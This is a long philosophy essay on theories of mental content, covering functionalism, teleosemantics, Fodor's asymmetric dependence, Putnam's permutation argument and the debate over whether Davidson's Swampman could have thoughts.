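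Block concluded that functionalism could apply only to "narrow" states, which depend on nothing outside the person. A cell-for-cell duplicate, created this minute, of a man who remembers his bar mitzvah would have the same functional organisation as the man. But the duplicate wouldn't remember his bar mitzvah, because he never had one. Block also used Putnam's case of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the stuff in the rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Putnam argued that someone there could have the same functional organisation as a person here but no beliefs about water, because they had never had any contact with it.

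### Roles that are too easy to fill

Block's main objection was that functional definitions attribute mental states to too many systems. It would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two states that satisfy the toy definition of pain. A much richer definition would exclude that machine, but Block imagined the government of China persuading a billion citizens to carry out a complete functional description of one person for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio and follows one simple rule, satellites display the current state to everyone, and the whole system controls an artificial body. If functionalism is true, this system has the mental states of the person it copies. Block doubted that it had any, and especially that it felt anything.

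Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that a thing that feels pain cannot have parts with the same kind of organisation. Block answered with a story about tiny intelligent aliens who fly ships the size of electrons and protons, imitating the particles so well that matter made of the ships behaves chemically like carbon and oxygen. A colonist who ate food grown from this matter would consist mostly of it within a few years, yet she would surely go on thinking and feeling.

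Some functionalists accept the result. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* contains a version of their reply, which is that an imagined friend with little men in his head is no less intelligent for having them, because they make no difference to what he does or would do. This reply is more convincing about representation than about feeling. The suggestion that some of the billion radio signals represent the position of the artificial hand is not very absurd. The machine with the recorded "ouch" is a better warning for theories of content, because it shows how little it can take to fill a role.

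Teleofunctionalists respond by changing what "role" means. Elliott Sober, in a 1985 paper, and William Lycan, in a 1987 book, proposed understanding the functions in functionalism as biologists understand the functions of organs. On the usual reading, these are selected-effect functions. A state is then a pain only if its function is to play the pain role. Block imagined money moving through the economy of Bolivia in a pattern that matched someone's mental states. On the teleofunctionalist view, the match would be a coincidence and the economy would have no mind. The proposal also allows for malfunction. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) notes that treating a function as a job is attractive partly because a thing can do its job more or less well. The Chinese system is harder to exclude because officials did assign each citizen a job, so a teleofunctionalist would have to add that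 jobs of that kind don't count.

The Brains Blog's *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?* reports two reasons Lycan gave in conversation for preferring his view. First, a state has countless causes and effects, and a theory of bare causal roles does not specify which of them matter. Second, Cummins's causal-role functions select some of them, but the selection depends on which capacity of the whole system interests us. The heart's thumping, for example, contributes to a doctor's diagnosis. Eric Thomson replied in the comments that our interests only determine which question we ask. Once biologists decide to study photosynthesis or how rats move their whiskers, they have to discover which parts contribute and how. They also find out what an enzyme does in a cell without studying its evolution.

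Historical accounts and accounts based on present organisation may both be right about different questions. *Teleological Functionalism* argues that selected-effect functions are suited to explaining why a feature is there, while functions within a system are suited to explaining how it works. A theory of content needs something from each, since it should explain both how a representation guides behaviour and what can make it wrong.

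According to teleofunctionalism, whether a state is a belief depends partly on history, but the theory does not settle what the belief is about. A philosopher could accept Lycan's account of belief and still hold that content depends only on present causal relations.

### Meaning as a place in a pattern of inference

Gilbert Harman and Block both developed versions of conceptual-role semantics, which extends functionalism to content. On this view, a state has the content P if its causal relations to perception, other states and action mirror P's relations to evidence, other propositions and what it would be reasonable to do. The word "and" is the easiest case. If a thinker moves from two beliefs to a third that combines them, and from the third back to either of the two, then whatever joins the parts of the third belief means "and", regardless of how the thinker came to reason this way.

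A belief with its content fixed in this way can be false, since snow may not arrive. Errors of reasoning are harder to account for. Suppose Tom regularly concludes that all swans are white from the fact that most are. If every inference he is disposed to make contributes to what he means, his "most" doesn't mean most, and he has not made a mistake. To treat it as a mistake, the theory must count only some of his inferences, or only those he would make under better conditions.

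The same choice arises when we compare people. A zoologist and a child draw different conclusions from "that is a whale", so if every inference counts, they have different beliefs and cannot disagree about whales. If only some inferences count, we need a principled way to separate those that define a concept from those that depend on what someone happens to know. W. V. Quine doubted that there was one. David Lewis and others suggested that an approximate match is enough, which is sensible but does not settle how close the match has to be.

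Twin Earth divides supporters of the view. If two thirsty hikers, one on each planet, head for the kitchen tap, the same belief and desire seem to explain what both do. Narrow content is whatever their states have in common, and narrow roles, which stop at the body's surface, are supposed to capture it. Block accepted that such roles cannot determine what the hikers' words refer to, and thought reference needed a second factor. Harman instead let the roles extend to the rivers and taps themselves, an approach Block called "long-arm".

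### Why a pattern alone does not fix reference

An argument of Putnam's shows that a narrow role cannot determine reference, however detailed it is. Suppose a system has three internal states, a, b and c, and a relation R that holds between a and b, between b and c, and between a and c. Suppose also that Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea is taller than Cal. We can read the states as representing the heights of Ann, Bea and Cal, in that order, with R standing for "is taller than", and this reading fits. But we can also move each label along by one person.

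| In the system | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| a | Ann | Bea |
| b | Bea | Cal |
| c | Cal | Ann |
| R holds for | Ann and Bea, Bea and Cal, Ann and Cal | Bea and Cal, Cal and Ann, Bea and Ann |

On the second reading, R stands for an odd relation based on the cycle Ann, Bea, Cal, Ann. One person has R to another exactly when the person before the first in the cycle is taller than the person before the second. Bea has R to Cal because Ann is taller than Bea. The internal pattern is unchanged, and every statement the system can make with these resources keeps its truth value. For example, "a has R to b" is still true, but it is now about Bea and Cal instead of Ann and Bea.

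The method is general. Let π be any way of shuffling the objects. If a name stood for x, let it stand for π(x), and let R hold on the new reading according to the rule

R(π(x), π(y)) on the new reading if and only if R(x, y) on the old one.

Putnam showed in 1981 that "cat" could stand for cherries and "mat" for trees without changing which sentences are true, as long as other words are reinterpreted to compensate.

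The mathematician Max Newman made a closely related point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who thought that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. Newman objected that we can give any collection with enough members any structure we like, provided we may choose the relation. If we know only that some relation has the right structure, we know very little except how many things there are. In the same way, the three states could equally represent three lakes or three numbers.

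One response is to exclude artificial relations such as the one in the second reading. This helps, but depth orders lakes as naturally as height orders people, so the three states would still fit both. With thousands of states and many relations among them, far fewer domains might fit naturally, which is why people who study language models remain interested in structure. It still seems possible for two real domains to share a structure, in which case something other than structure must determine which one the states represent.

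The more effective response adds causal links. If seeing Ann activates a, and seeing Bea activates b, the shuffled reading no longer fits the facts. Putnam objected that we could reinterpret the word "causes" too. But the proposal is that a refers to Ann because Ann causes it, however anyone reads the sentence stating the proposal, just as a bridge stays up whatever "gravity" means. This response does bring back the disjunction problem, since Bea in a wig may also activate a.

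### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the problem of error with causal links alone, and without any appeal to what caused a state in the past. Cats and small foxes both cause Joan's state R. But foxes cause it only because cats do, since a fox sets it off by looking like a cat. If cats stopped having this effect on her, foxes would stop too. If foxes stopped, perhaps because she had learned to look at their tails, cats would still set it off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories sets out the theory, R means "cat" if:

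1. It is a law that cats cause R.
2. If anything else causes R, its doing so depends on cats causing R, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time.

An error occurs when something other than a cat causes R through a dependent link. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell came to make the dogs salivate only because food already did, but that dependence is on an earlier stage of their training, so salivating doesn't mean "food".

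Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that an electrode in the right place could produce R in Joan whether or not cats did. Since an electrode could probably produce almost any brain state, condition 2 would almost never hold. They also pointed to jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called "jade". If either mineral stopped causing the thought, the other would too, so neither link is more basic.

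Fodor discussed a further problem about the causal steps between the cat and the state. Suppose cats affect Joan only by producing one pattern on her retina. If cats changed their appearance, they would no longer cause R, but the old pattern still would. The link from cats to R therefore depends on the link from the pattern to R, so the theory implies that R means the pattern. In reality, many different sights and sounds of cats cause R, so there is no single link on which all the others depend, and the theory may give R no content at all.

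Most critics also want to know why the dependence holds. The natural explanation is that Joan's state means "cat" and she mistakes the fox for one, but this assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain. A defender can reply that Fodor's theory is only an account of what content consists in, and that biology or psychology may explain how the dependence arose in Joan. This reply avoids the circularity, and it also suggests that in actual creatures the dependence usually results from learning or evolution, even if the theory doesn't require it to.

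### Success and interpretation

Ramsey suggested in 1927 that a chicken's belief that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous might be no more than its avoiding such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, so the belief is true if they are poisonous. Jamie Whyte developed this suggestion in 1990 under the name "success semantics". Much like Papineau, he holds that a belief is true under the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it leads to, whatever desires lie behind them. For example, Ana may go to the fridge to drink the milk or to pour it away. Either action succeeds if there is milk in the fridge and fails if there is none, so her belief is true in the first case and false in the second.

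Papineau uses selection and learning to explain what desires are for, so without history, success semantics needs another account of desire. Wittgenstein made fun of the idea that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. If a punch in the stomach took away someone's appetite for an apple, he pointed out, the punch would be what he had wanted all along. Whyte looked instead to what normally satisfies a desire and rewards the behaviour that led to it, which excludes the punch only because of the word "normally".

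Dennett starts from the whole agent rather than assigning contents to inner states one at a time. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by asking which move a rational player who wanted to win would make. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance. In his view, a system believes that P if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour and the best predictions come from attributing that belief to it. The interpreter begins with the beliefs the system ought to have, given its surroundings and needs, and then allows for errors when doing so improves the predictions. For example, someone who reaches into an empty biscuit tin probably thinks there are biscuits in it.

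Dennett's critics complain that this makes content depend on observers, whose own beliefs then need explaining. He answers that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Some functionalists worry instead about his reliance on rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat the principles of rational thought as idealisations of how people actually think, like Boyle's law for gases, and so as part of an ordinary causal theory. Dennett's theory helps with questions about reference because it considers the agent in its surroundings, which rules out many shuffled readings. But if two interpretations predict equally well, he accepts that no further fact makes one of them correct. His theory is also less ahistorical than his rule suggests, because he often appeals to evolution to say what a creature ought to believe and want.

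### Functions without a past

Other philosophers keep the teleosemantic idea that content depends on functions, but define the functions by what is true now. They hope to avoid several objections to historical theories, such as that we often do not know the relevant history, and that the past seems unable to add anything to what a state can now cause. They also want to say that Swampman, an imagined being who duplicates a person but has no past, has thoughts.

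Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation. In his account, a regulatory system, such as the one that controls body temperature, can carry the information that it has reached its goal state. It feeds information about its own state and output back into itself and uses this feedback to move closer to the goal. A part has the function of doing whatever such a system regulates it to do. A neural state in a toad therefore represents prey if something in the toad regulates that state to occur when prey is present. If the state occurs without prey, it is in error, and the regulating system would tend to correct it.

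Bence Nanay bases functions on biological fitness. A trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which also includes the reproduction of relatives. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, since pumping would help. Nanay rejects historical functions because they belong to types of trait, and he thinks traits cannot be sorted into types without already using their functions.

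He applies the theory to "pragmatic representations", the states that immediately guide action. To pick up a cup, a person must represent its location, size and weight. A state represents these properties if carrying information about them would contribute to fitness, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information. In 2005, Marshall Abrams had proposed replacing past selection with probabilities about the present effects of traits, and Mark Bauer later built a theory on Cummins's functions.

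### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that all theories of this kind fail because they depend on dispositions. Schroeder's theory requires the mechanism that produces a representation to be disposed to change it when it does not fit the world, and Nanay's requires some mechanism to be disposed to increase fitness when the representation carries the right information.

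An object can have a disposition without displaying it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, though it won't dissolve in water. But some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A knight in armour is not vulnerable, partly because of the armour. On Hundertmark's definition, an object has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if an object with the same relevant properties would do M in C under standard conditions. This allows for both cases, because the armour is among the knight's relevant properties, while the absence of cling film is among the standard conditions for the sugar.

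The definition has to treat the rest of the body and the environment in one of these two ways. Suppose it counts them as relevant properties, like the armour. A person's visual system will not correct its states to fit the scene if she is blindfolded, her optic nerves are severed, or the room is dark. On Schroeder's theory, her visual states then lose their content. Yet people in total darkness can have visual imagery and hallucinations, and a 1995 study found that visual imagery is possible even in patients with damage to the visual cortex.

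Nanay's theory has a similar result for an animal that cannot reproduce because there are no others of its kind, or one whose keepers protect it and arrange its breeding. Nothing the animal does would increase its fitness, so on his theory it has no pragmatic representations. Nanay uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere movements, so the theory also implies that the animal never acts. But an injured animal, or one in a zoo, clearly does act.

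Suppose instead that the standard conditions include healthy eyes, intact nerves and good light, as well as the absence of cling film. The blindfolded person then keeps the disposition, and her states keep their content. But something has to make these conditions standard, and Sungho Choi has argued that which conditions are standard depends on the disposition. Aluminium is superconductive because of what it does at about −272°C, but water is not fragile just because it would break at that temperature. For perception, the standard conditions must include a whole body in working order and an environment that suits it. Hundertmark, following Neander, thinks that a system is in working order when it is disposed to function as designed, and that "design" in biology refers to past selection. If they are right, a theory that relies on these conditions also depends on history.

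The argument applies to any theory that makes content depend on what particular states or mechanisms are disposed to do, if they need a suitable body or environment to do it. Bauer's is such a theory. Fodor's arguably is too, since cats do not cause R in Joan when she cannot see or hear them, and so is Whyte's, which uses the word "normally".

### Can an ahistorical theorist escape?

If content disappeared in the dark, a hallucination in a dark room would have no content and so could not be mistaken. Confining roles to the inside of the brain would make content more stable, since inner links can survive a blindfold. But the roles would then lose the causal links to the world that excluded the shuffled readings, and would no longer determine reference. A theorist who wants content to be about the world therefore has to say which conditions are standard without appealing to history.

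We could use present statistics to decide which conditions are standard. Most people's visual systems are connected to working eyes, so the blindfold would count as a departure from the standard. But if an epidemic blinded nearly everyone, blindness would become standard. A machine that is the only one of its kind has no population to set a standard for it, and neither does Swampman.

Hundertmark thinks the best hope is to attach functions to types of mechanism instead of individual ones, and cites Gualtiero Piccinini. The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021) presents a view of this kind as a third option alongside causal roles and selected effects. On this view, functions are contributions to goals, and in Piccinini's work the basic goals of organisms include survival and reproduction. A person's failing eyes would still have the function of eyes, because eyes in general contribute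 to such goals. This avoids the blindfold problem, but the theorist must now say what makes two organs the same type, which is the question that led Nanay to give up types. Biologists often appeal to common descent, which is a historical answer.

We could also define standard conditions by the smallest change that would get the mechanism working. If someone took off the blindfold, turned on the light or rejoined the nerve, the visual system would again correct its states to fit the scene. William Harvey worked out how the heart and blood vessels fit together two centuries before Darwin, so we can evidently learn a good deal about what a body's parts need in order to work from how the body is organised. Hundertmark's claim that design is an inherently historical notion is the least secure step in his argument, and he offers little support for it. For a creature whose parts fit together closely,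 the smallest change may well identify the right conditions without any appeal to history.

Present organisation is less likely to give a state its meaning when the state belongs to a part that would work equally well in different surroundings. Suppose a small network takes a stream of numbers as input, and one of its states becomes active whenever the numbers jump. Nothing is connected to the network now. The state would detect a sudden brightening if the network were connected to a light sensor, or a sudden noise if it were connected to a microphone, and neither connection would be a smaller change than the other. An ahistorical theorist can say that the state has no definite content until someone plugs the network in, but a historical theorist can ask which device supplied the numbers during training.

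## Would an exact duplicate with no past have thoughts?

On a historical account, content requires a past, but a thing could in principle come into existence without one. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined himself standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Nobody notices anything wrong when the replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and produces what look like philosophy articles.

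Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and did not mean "house" by the sound he made, because he had never learned the word. Davidson could not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds, or have any thoughts. He took the case to support the view that what people think depends partly on their past dealings with the world. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and had also denied that it had thoughts. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with what Swampman had never learned, while she was more concerned with his missing evolutionary history.

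Critics have since turned the case against historical theories:

1. At the moment he forms, Swampman has thoughts.
2. At that moment he has no history of selection or learning.
3. If a historical account of content is true, nothing could have thoughts without such a history.
4. So no historical account of content is true.

Premise 2 is part of the story, at least at first. Premise 1 is quite intuitive, even to people who end up rejecting it. Papineau imagines a swamp duplicate of himself and allows that it might be unable to think about Nelson's Column, with which it has had no contact. But he admits it seems odd to deny that the creature can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in, or the attractions of the dry bank.

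### Is Swampman the same kind of thing as a person?

Davidson, Millikan and Neander all deny premise 1. Their dispute with the critics might be merely verbal, like one that Millikan takes from William James. Some campers walked round a tree while a squirrel on it kept moving so that its belly always faced them. They had been on every side of the tree but never behind the squirrel, so whether they went round the squirrel depends only on how we choose to use "go round". Perhaps we are equally free to choose whether to call what Swampman does "thinking". Neander appeals to biologists, who classify animals by descent and so would not count Swampman as human. Millikan asks what difference it makes whether we follow the biologists, and tries to show that there is a real one.

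Millikan's argument uses the idea of a real kind, a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that some of them are a reliable guide to the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes most harmful changes. Davidson belongs to one real kind with Swampman, because they have the same inner constitution, and to another, the human species, with the reader, because they share a history. It does not follow that Swampman and the reader belong to any real kind together. We can reason that humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts this inference, but its last step relies on our having stipulated that Swampman is a copy of Davidson. No process makes swamp creatures resemble humans in general, so she thinks no science could cover both.

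She adds that thinking is an activity with a purpose, and that nothing in Swampman's head evolved to form beliefs or remove contradictions. Thinking is therefore no more his brain's function than any other use it could serve, such as making good soup for a cannibal.

This is a good argument that Swampman isn't human, but a weaker one that he doesn't think, because thinkers need not form a kind in the way that a species does. Intelligent aliens, for example, would think without being human.

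Millikan's second argument does not depend on any view about species. Suppose we say that one of Swampman's states is about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to have it when she appears. His actual behaviour is a poor guide to his dispositions. He may mistake her sister Elise for her in the garden and never find out, and he may never come across molybdenum. We therefore have to ask what he would do in situations that do not arise, which brings back Hundertmark's problem of deciding which conditions are standard. He would not recognise Davidson's wife in some disguises, and if we let him travel, he might mistake a woman in Australia for her. We would presumably let him have glasses if he needs them, but it is unclear whether we should also give him an electron microscope and its manual. If there were enough mechanical rabbits near him, his "rabbit" state would respond mainly to machines.

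The conditions in which Davidson developed each concept could help to narrow the choice, but Swampman has not developed any concepts. The argument is strong for thoughts about particular people and unusual substances. It is weaker for a state that registers where the bank is and guides Swampman's legs towards it, because the organisation of his body may be enough to identify the conditions the state needs.

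### The comparison with water

Historical theorists, including Papineau, used to say that a good theory can overrule an intuition. *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001) describes how a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed Papineau's mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau's first thought was that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On the usual view, killing a person is clearly worse because people make plans and form relationships, and a creature with no representations could do neither.

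David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson made a similar objection in 1997. They imagined surgeons using silicon implants to treat patients who had lost the ability to form certain beliefs. If an implant restored everything those beliefs used to do, it would be absurd for a patient to complain that the implant lacked a history of natural selection. A historical theorist might reply that the implant has a history of a sort, because a technician designed it. So suppose an exact copy of the implant forms overnight from stray molecules in the laboratory, and the surgeon uses it by mistake. The patient still seems to have no reason to complain.

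Papineau answers both objections by denying premise 3. He treats teleosemantics as an empirical reduction, not an analysis of our concepts. People picked out water as the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers, and chemists later discovered that this liquid was H₂O. Similarly, everyday thought picks out beliefs by their role, and according to teleosemantics, states with a certain selection history fill that role in the actual world. A traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert would be delighted to find a pool of XYZ, but that is no evidence that water isn't H₂O. In the same way, our concern for swamp people and for the patient depends on the role their states play, even though something unusual fills that role.

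Whether an imaginary Swampman has "beliefs" depends on what the word refers to. He has none if it always refers to the kind of state that fills the role of belief in the actual world, but he does have them if it refers to whatever fills that role in the imagined situation. In 2001 Papineau thought the choice made no important difference to teleosemantics.

This protects the theory from the Swampman objection, but it also makes the theory less distinctive. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in 2002 that it hardly differed from a functionalist theory on which the role determines what counts as a belief. If the role is also what patients and surgeons care about, a functionalist will ask why we shouldn't identify belief with it.

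The implant cases allow a reply that is easier to accept, because most of the patient's brain has an ordinary past. Suppose the implant replaces only the producer of a signal, and the patient's brain still uses the signal as before. On a theory like Papineau's, the signal's content depends on the function of its consumer, so the signal can arguably keep its content even though its new producer is an accident. This reply fails if the implant also replaces the consumer, and it doesn't help explain how Swampman could have thoughts.

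Papineau accepts that swamp people would be a serious problem if they actually existed. Chemists can disregard a few molecules of heavy water, but if much of the liquid in our rivers had been XYZ, the claim that water is H₂O would have been false.

### Can a past explain what a state does now?

Peter Schulte argued in 2020 that identifying content with a history of selection is not like identifying water with H₂O. We had to investigate to find out that water covers 71 per cent of the earth, but nobody thinks that this is what makes something water. H₂O has a better claim because molecular structure explains the properties by which we recognise water. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain the role of a belief in the same way. A belief leads to action because of how the brain is now, and Swampman, whose brain is the same, acts the same without the history.

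Schulte suggested that historical theorists should appeal instead to the idea that true judgements meet a standard, which a history of selection might explain. Papineau doubts that this helps. If the standard is that people really ought to judge truly, selection can't explain it. Even if our knuckles evolved for hitting, it does not follow that we ought to hit people. If the standard is more like the convention of wearing a tie with a suit, ahistorical theories can also supply one, since they too distinguish true judgements from false ones. Finally, the standard might be that truth is what our minds are for. History does seem necessary to explain that, but Papineau's opponents deny that it is part of the everyday idea of representation.

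His own answer is that Schulte is asking for the wrong explanation. What defines a kind must explain why certain features go together across its members, but it need not explain why each member has them. The density of water does not cause its conductivity, and a horse's mane does not cause its hooves, so something else must explain why these features occur together. In water, the explanation is molecular structure, but in other kinds it is historical. All copies of *Moby-Dick* have the same opening words because people copied them from one original. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and can swoop because natural selection repeatedly favoured whatever helped animals to catch insects in flight, not because they inherited these traits from a common ancestor.

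Papineau thinks that representation is a kind of this last sort. He lists five features that tend to occur together in animals:

- An inner state prompts behaviour that suits some condition in the world, and the mechanism that produces the state keeps it roughly in step with that condition.
- The animal has a range of such states for a range of related conditions, as a frog has for insects in different directions.
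- Many different stimuli can produce the same state, as when a monkey recognises a leopard from several angles or half hidden by leaves.
- Intermediate states, such as representations of edges, contribute to later ones, such as representations of solid shapes.
- Conditioning adjusts both what produces the states and what the animal does in response.

Sophisticated eyes have evolved independently in dozens of lineages, so common descent can't explain why these features cluster. Papineau concludes that they cluster because of selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances, and that to represent something is to have a state with that history. He was previously neutral about the word "belief", but now says it names this historical kind even when we talk about imaginary creatures. Swampman therefore has no beliefs, and premise 1 is false.

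Papineau is right that a shared past can explain why features cluster, and this is enough to answer Schulte's claim that only something inside a state could define it. But this answer may not settle anything about Swampman. If lightning in the swamp also produced a bird that lived by catching flies on the wing, Papineau would deny that it was an aerial insectivore, because he holds that nothing is one unless the relevant selection has shaped it. An ecologist would surely count the bird as one, since it eats the same food as swallows, catches it in the same way, and competes with them for it. If history isn't essential to being an aerial insectivore, the kind Papineau uses as his model, we need a further reason to think that it is essential to representation.

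The five features may also belong together because the task of fitting behaviour to distant conditions requires them. A monkey that could recognise leopards from only one angle would often fail to escape them, so any system that is good at this task probably needs something like the third feature. Selection explains how animals came to meet such requirements, but learning or engineering might produce the same cluster, and a kind defined by the task would include Swampman. Papineau could reply, correctly, that the features occur together in Swampman only by accident, but this may show only that Swampman is an accidental member of the kind.

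Papineau himself says history might not add much to our understanding of how representation works today. His argument supports using history to classify representational systems, but not to explain why a particular animal did what it did.

### Pulse World

Some of the appeal of premise 1 comes from the idea that a mind depends only on what is in the head. Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, tries to refute that idea. He imagines a planet, Pulse World, that a spinning star hits with a burst of radiation a hundred times a second. A human who went there would rave, because the pulses would keep pushing her brain from one state into another. The Pulselings, who evolved there, have brains much like ours but very different bodies, and the pulses help move their brains through the sequences of states that control those bodies properly. They can build motorways and study philosophy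 on Pulse World, but on earth they would rave.

Paula, a Pulseling, is driving along a motorway and is excited to see the sign for her exit. Edna, a human, is playing the saxophone and is afraid that it will squeak. For a moment between two pulses, everything in Paula's head is exactly as it is in Edna's.

Fisher defends the possibility of such a case by starting with a single neuron that fires only when both of its inputs are active. A pulse that added some stimulation could make it fire when either input is active. Fisher assumes that some possible pulse could make each simple change like this, and that one pulse could combine many of them. That pulse could then redirect activity throughout a brain like Edna's until the brain was suited to running a Pulseling's body. Real radiation strong enough to do this might destroy the neurons, but Fisher claims only that the case is conceivable, as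 Putnam did for XYZ.

A critic could say that Paula isn't thinking and that the pulses are just jerking her brain about. Fisher replies that human neurons work as they do only because of a steady supply of oxygen-rich blood. If we discovered that our own thinking depended on pulses from the sun, we would not conclude that nobody had ever had a thought.

The case so far doesn't show that Swampman lacks thoughts. His whole body matches Davidson's, and he lives in the same surroundings. A functionalist who takes surroundings into account can distinguish Paula from Edna by the pulses about to arrive and still say that Swampman thinks. To exclude this view, Fisher supposes that someone removes both brains between two pulses and puts them in identical vats. He then relies on a principle of mental inertia, which holds that changing things outside someone's head makes no significant difference to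 her mental life until it changes something inside. By this principle, Paula is still thinking about her exit and Edna about her saxophone for the rest of that hundredth of a second. Their brains are the same and so are their surroundings, so the difference must lie in their pasts.

Fisher claims only that we are strongly committed to the principle, not that it has been proved. A functionalist could answer that thinking about an exit takes longer than a hundredth of a second, so neither brain has a definite thought in the time available. Even if Fisher is right about the vats, it doesn't follow that a creature with no history has no thoughts. History might be needed to decide what a state means only when present facts allow two interpretations, as they do for a brain that could run either of two bodies. Historical theorists who say that we should ignore intuitions about imaginary swamp people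 also can't rely on this case, because Pulse World is imaginary too.

### The first creature with a representation

Papineau's 2001 reply works only if there are few or no actual creatures like Swampman. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that there have been many. His example is schematic, but it fits the rabbits whose neurons fire at the sight of dogs. The first such rabbit has the neurons only because of a mutation, while its offspring inherit them partly because the neurons saved their parent. Parent and offspring freeze at the same dogs, yet on a historical account only the offspring's neurons mean that there is a dog. Every type of representation had a first bearer, so Peters concludes that there have been many such cases.

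Peters argues that gradual evolution does not help, because even a very small step from a non-representational state to a representational one must have happened in some animal first. He also doubts that learning could give that first animal's state its content, because an animal does not learn to see a red, round thing as red and round.

Denying content to one new state in a rabbit is much easier than denying a man all his thoughts. Peters acknowledges that his argument extends to selected-effect theories of function in general. On any such theory, a new trait has no function in its first bearer, however useful it is. Someone who accepts this about hearts and wings should not find it much stranger about representations. The rabbit's state may also have some relevant past, since it feeds into mechanisms for movement that have long had functions.

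Peters mentions a further argument from Graham Macdonald that if the first rabbit's neurons did not represent dogs, selection cannot have favoured them for representing dogs. Historical theorists can accept this. Selection favoured the neurons for an ordinary causal effect, making rabbits freeze when dogs were near, and the neurons came to represent dogs as a result.

The argument is more troubling for philosophers such as Dretske and Michael Tye, who have explained conscious experience by the content of certain states. If they also hold a historical theory of content, they must say that the first animal with such a state was not conscious, although its offspring were and behaved in the same way. Consciousness would then seem to make no difference to behaviour. A historical theory of content alone does not imply this.

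### Would scientists need to know?

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees with Millikan and Papineau that Swampman is not a counterexample. To use him as one, we would first have to show that he has representations, which is the point in dispute. Richmond thinks the case is better understood as an illustration of how scientists reason. Neuroscientists disable part of an animal's brain to see whether the animal can still do a task. Researchers show toads cardboard worms to find out which features of prey matter to them, and it would be silly to object that the cardboard is not prey. We can likewise imagine a person without his history and ask whether scientists could still explain what he does.

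Suppose Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman goes to another, and neither team knows which of them it has. Each team uses brain scans, response times and computer models to study how its subject finds his way around, remembers things and tells shapes apart, and attributes representations to him in the usual way. Richmond argues that the two teams' models would predict behaviour equally well and be equally useful to doctors. If so, explanations that attribute representations do not depend on a history of selection. Millikan and Papineau think that a scientific kind's role in science determines its nature. If they are right, we should not define representation by history. This argument does not depend on premise 1 or premise 3.

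Some philosophers find the Swampman story too absurd to teach us anything. Millikan notes that biologists laugh at it, because large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when their ingredients collide at random. Physics seems to allow a body's decomposition to run in reverse, but a Swampman formed that way would run backwards too, with light coming out of his eyes and memories of what he was about to do. *Why Swampman Would Not Even Get as Far as Thinking It Was Davidson* argues that the thought experiment defeats itself because it ignores that Swampman appears suddenly, in a different place from Davidson. Richmond answers that a thought experiment can be unrealistic as long as its unrealistic features don't affect the conclusion.

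Experiments that disable part of a brain can mislead if another part takes over its work, so Richmond looks for anything that might make up for Swampman's missing history, and finds nothing plausible. But both teams know a lot about what human vision is good for, and scientists learned this by studying people with a past. If a team uses this knowledge to decide that a state represents a face and not just a pattern of light, human history may contribute to the explanation even though the subject has none of his own. Richmond could answer that the attribution works equally well for Swampman, whatever led the team to make it.

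The remaining dispute is about what scientists use the notion of representation to explain. Richmond limits his conclusion to explanations of how someone's physical organisation supports abilities such as navigation and memory, and for these his argument is strong. History is plainly relevant to Papineau's question of why so many unrelated animals have similar representational systems. But Papineau would have to show that scientists are answering that question when they say that a group of neurons represents a location. They usually seem to be trying to find out how the animal gets home.

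### How soon could Swampman have thoughts?

Davidson thought that Swampman could come to have thoughts, but would first need time to acquire a causal history. If only the evolution of a lineage counted, Swampman would never have thoughts, though his distant descendants might. If learning counts too, he might have them soon. Richmond points out that, if selection includes learning and differential survival, Swampman has some history by the end of his first morning.

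Suppose Swampman is thirsty, and seeing water puts his brain in a state that makes him reach for it. He drinks, and the reward strengthens the link between the state and the reaching. On Dretske's later theory, learning has to recruit the state as a cause of reaching, but Swampman already had this link when the lightning created him. A theorist could instead require only that success keep the link in place. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes roughly this constraint, on which content depends on structures that get their function from what causes them to persist. Shea's theory may have a similar result, since reaching for water helps Swampman to persist.

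Swampman would begin to have thoughts about some things sooner than others. He might represent water and the bank within hours, but he would need to meet Davidson's wife before any of his states could be about her, and he might never have a thought about molybdenum. Like Block's duplicate, he would never really remember the childhood he seems to remember.

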